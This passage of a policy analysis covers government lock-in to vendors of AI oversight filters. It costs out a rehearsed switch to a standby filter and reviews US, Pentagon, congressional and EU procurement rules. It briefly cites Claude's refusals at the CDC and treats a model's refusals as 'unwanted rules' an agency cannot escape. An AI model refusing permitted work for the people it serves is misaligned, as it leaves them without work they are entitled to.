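Suppose a defence supply agency uses AI agents to handle 6,000 requests for spare parts a day, or 250 an hour. At 8 a.m. on a Monday, the vendor's oversight layer stops for good. The agency owns the gateway, which fails closed, so the agents stop too. The agency has also already accredited and installed an open-weight filter.

For the first six hours the AI stays off while four engineers connect the standby filter, send it planted attacks and replay the previous day's traffic. During that time 1,500 requests arrive. The agency needs 13 clerks to handle the 300 that can't wait, at 15 minutes each. The other 1,200 go into a queue.

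The AI then runs for three days with extra checks, handling the queue and 18,000 new requests. The standby filter isn't well tuned yet and flags 4% of them, and each flag takes a reviewer five minutes. A tenth of the requests would change an existing order, and a supervisor takes three minutes to approve each change. After 78 hours the engineers have tuned the filter well enough for the agency to return to its normal rules.

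| Hours after the cut-off | Work | Staff-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6, AI off | Clerks handle 300 urgent requests | 75 |
| 0–6, AI off | Four engineers connect and test the standby filter | 24 |
| 6–78, AI on with extra checks | Reviewers clear 768 flagged requests | 64 |
| 6–78, AI on with extra checks | Supervisors approve 1,920 changes | 96 |
| 6–78, AI on with extra checks | Two engineers tune the filter during three day shifts | 48 |
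| Total | | 307 |

Now suppose the agency has no standby and needs 30 days to install and accredit one. Its clerks have to process 1,200 urgent requests a day by hand, which takes 300 staff-hours, or 38 people. Over the 30 days, they spend 9,000 staff-hours on this work, and 144,000 other requests pile up.

A full rehearsal takes about as much staff time as the real event, so two a year would take 614 hours. Being ready saves 8,693 hours if the vendor disappears. On average, the drills save more staff time than they use if the yearly chance of losing the vendor is above about 7%. If the agency rehearses at one depot with a tenth of the traffic, the threshold falls to about 2%, because only the engineers' work doesn't shrink. The calculation leaves out the price of the standby, which would raise the threshold, and the harm from 144,000 delayed requests, which would lower it.

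The drill would also reveal problems that a written plan can miss. The standby might need to check its licence with a server that the old vendor runs, or the only person with the gateway's password might be on leave. During the CrowdStrike outage, some organisations found that the recovery keys for their crashed computers were on servers that had also crashed.

A rehearsed exit also improves the buyer's bargaining position while the vendor is still under contract. Suppose a ready standby saves the ministry the $15 million for accreditation and half of the $25 million for retuning and training. The ministry's switching cost falls from $60 million to $32.5 million, and the highest yearly premium the vendor can charge falls from $12 million to $6.5 million. If the vendor had been charging the full premium, the standby would be worth up to $5.5 million a year even if the ministry never switched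 to it.

### What US buying rules require

Some of these terms are already compulsory for American civilian agencies. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, sets out the rules. They cover solicitations from September 30, 2025 onward and renewals of older contracts. Contracts must protect against lock-in, for example through portable data and models, rights to code written under the contract, and clear pricing. Vendors must give agencies the access and time to test the system regularly, using data the vendor can't see. The memo encourages, but does not require, a right to return to an earlier version when a new one performs badly.

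The memo does not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI that is part of a national security system, so it leaves out most of the military uses in the Anthropic dispute. It also exempts common commercial products that contain some AI but mainly do something else. That exemption could matter more as large security firms buy guardrail makers, because an agency might decide that the memo doesn't cover a filter that has become one feature of a firewall.

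The General Services Administration (GSA) has gone further with a standard clause for AI contracts. It published drafts in 2026, and BSA, a software industry group, asked it to revise the duties on change notices and data portability. GSA then issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations, effective October 19 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause is therefore in force, but GSA can rescind it, and a formal rulemaking with public comment has yet to follow. Some commenters were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

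The clause gives the government several of the rights that a buyer of oversight needs:

- The vendor must make reasonable efforts to offer a replacement model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- Within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens guardrails or performance, the vendor must report it.
- The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, and may suspend use at any time.
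- For AI agents, the vendor must supply a summary of recorded steps and of who among its reviewers had access, as far as the system records them.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that the clause overrides any conflicting vendor policy or online terms. A vendor therefore probably could not block the government's tests by citing standard terms that forbid customers to probe its safeguards.

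Each right has a gap. The seven-day notice period starts when the vendor identifies the change, so if the vendor takes 20 days to notice that an update has ruined a filter, the agency may not hear about it for 27 days. If a company retires a model that an integrator resells, the integrator must pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to supply a successor, but it can't keep the old model running. Zava also describes a duty to delete government data and custom developments, including tuned parameters, when the contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects secrets, but an agency would lose its tuned filter if it forgot to export it first.

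The clause also says that a contractor doesn't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to a fully open model, one whose code, training data and parameters are all public. Will notes that this exception doesn't cover models with only public parameters. Most leading open-weight models keep their training data private, so a contractor that wanted to offer a foreign one as a fallback would have to prove more than it would for a fully open model.

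None of the terms in these accounts obliges a vendor to keep supplying the government. The clause makes it easier for an agency to notice a bad change and leave the vendor, but it would help little if the agency had no alternative.

### The Pentagon's reform and two proposals in Congress

Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an overhaul of military buying on November 7, 2025. According to Bright and colleagues, it requires contractors to keep "at least two qualified sources for critical program content". The stated aim is to prevent vendor lock-in. The policy is in force, but no public guidance appears to settle whether an oversight layer counts as critical program content.

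Another part of the reform may discourage state ownership. As Green explains, officials must look first for a commercial product, then try to modify one, and develop their own only if both fail. An officer following that order would tend to buy a finished oversight layer with the vendor's rules and log formats built in. The older guidance would do little to correct this. Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's software rules supported buying in separate modules but gave weak or no direction on how to trace which model version produced a result, when to retrain, and what to do when performance drifts.

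The bill that Senators Jim Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October 2026 would improve the flow of information by requiring the largest AI contractors to report thefts and serious vulnerabilities quickly. Vincent reports that they would also have to certify at least every 90 days that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate. The secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations. As of early December, there was no sign of a vote on the bill.

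The bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents runs from discovery. Neither SolarWinds nor Microsoft discovered its own intruders, so the deadline would have changed little in either case until someone else noticed them. The bill also covers only companies with deals of $100 million or more, so a specialist that supplied the filters for a whole command under a $20 million contract would not have to report incidents.

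Congress often folds smaller defence bills into the annual defence authorization act. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). No public account appears to show that either version contains the Banks and Gillibrand proposal or a rule on who must own the oversight layer. The 2026 act ordered the Pentagon to form a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, and that framework could one day include an ownership rule.

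### Europe's overseers for suppliers to banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 17, 2025, is a stronger model. A company must have a tested exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical function. The contract for that service must provide for audits, a transition period and the return of the company's data in an accessible format. The company must also consider whether it relies too heavily on one supplier.

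The act also lets European supervisors examine the suppliers themselves. In November 2025 they named 19 technology companies as critical to the financial system, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A lead overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with yearly sales of $300 billion, the maximum is about $8 million a day, or $1.5 billion over six months.

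This power doesn't depend on any one bank's ability to leave, so it works even when a locked-in bank could punish its vendor only by cancelling. But the overseers' recommendations aren't binding. If a supplier ignores one, national authorities can order banks to suspend the service as a last resort. That threat is hard to believe when hundreds of banks use the same cloud and have no alternative.

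The act does not cover ministries, armies or power companies. Power companies have separate EU cybersecurity duties, but their suppliers have no comparable European overseer. A government could copy the scheme by naming the oversight vendors that its agencies share and giving one regulator the right to inspect them. The regulator would need staff who understand the products and, for a foreign vendor, probably the cooperation of the vendor's home government.

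### Which danger each measure eases

The table shows how each measure fares against four cases: CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, the theft of government email through Microsoft in 2023, the American order that stopped two Claude models in June 2026, and Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The entries are inferences from how each measure works, and they assume each case had happened to an AI oversight layer.

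Outages are the easiest danger to prepare for, because everyone notices them and a standby system can take over. Most measures against a break-in help only after someone has detected it, so independent logs are the first priority. Unwanted rules are the hardest to escape, because the state can own every part of the layer and still depend on a model that refuses some requests.

| Measure | Outage | Break-in | Withdrawal | Unwanted rules |
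|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned gateway and logs | Partly: the buyer chooses what keeps running | Yes: a customer's log revealed the theft | Only with a standby | No: the model still refuses |
| Open-weight filter on the buyer's machines | Yes | After detection | For the filter, not the model | For the filter, not the model |
| Two suppliers, as in the Pentagon's reform | Yes, unless they share a cloud | After detection | Not if one order covers both | Partly: their refusals may overlap |
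| Version pinning | Yes, if it covers detection rules | No | Only on the buyer's machines | Delays them |
| Weekly export of logs and settings | No | Helps the investigation | Speeds the move | Makes leaving cheaper |
| Escrow | Too slow | No | Perhaps, if the holder is abroad | No |
| Rehearsed exit | Yes | After detection | Yes | Makes leaving cheaper |
| Budget office memo, in force | Partly, where contracts allow a return to the old version | No | Partly, through portability | Partly, through the agency's own tests |
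| GSA clause, in force | No | Perhaps, through prompt reports | Only for planned retirements | Partly, through time to test new versions |
| Banks and Gillibrand bill, proposed | No | Yes, once the vendor knows | No | No |
| EU-style oversight of suppliers, in force for finance | Yes, through tested exit plans | Partly, through inspections | Partly, through tested exit plans | No |
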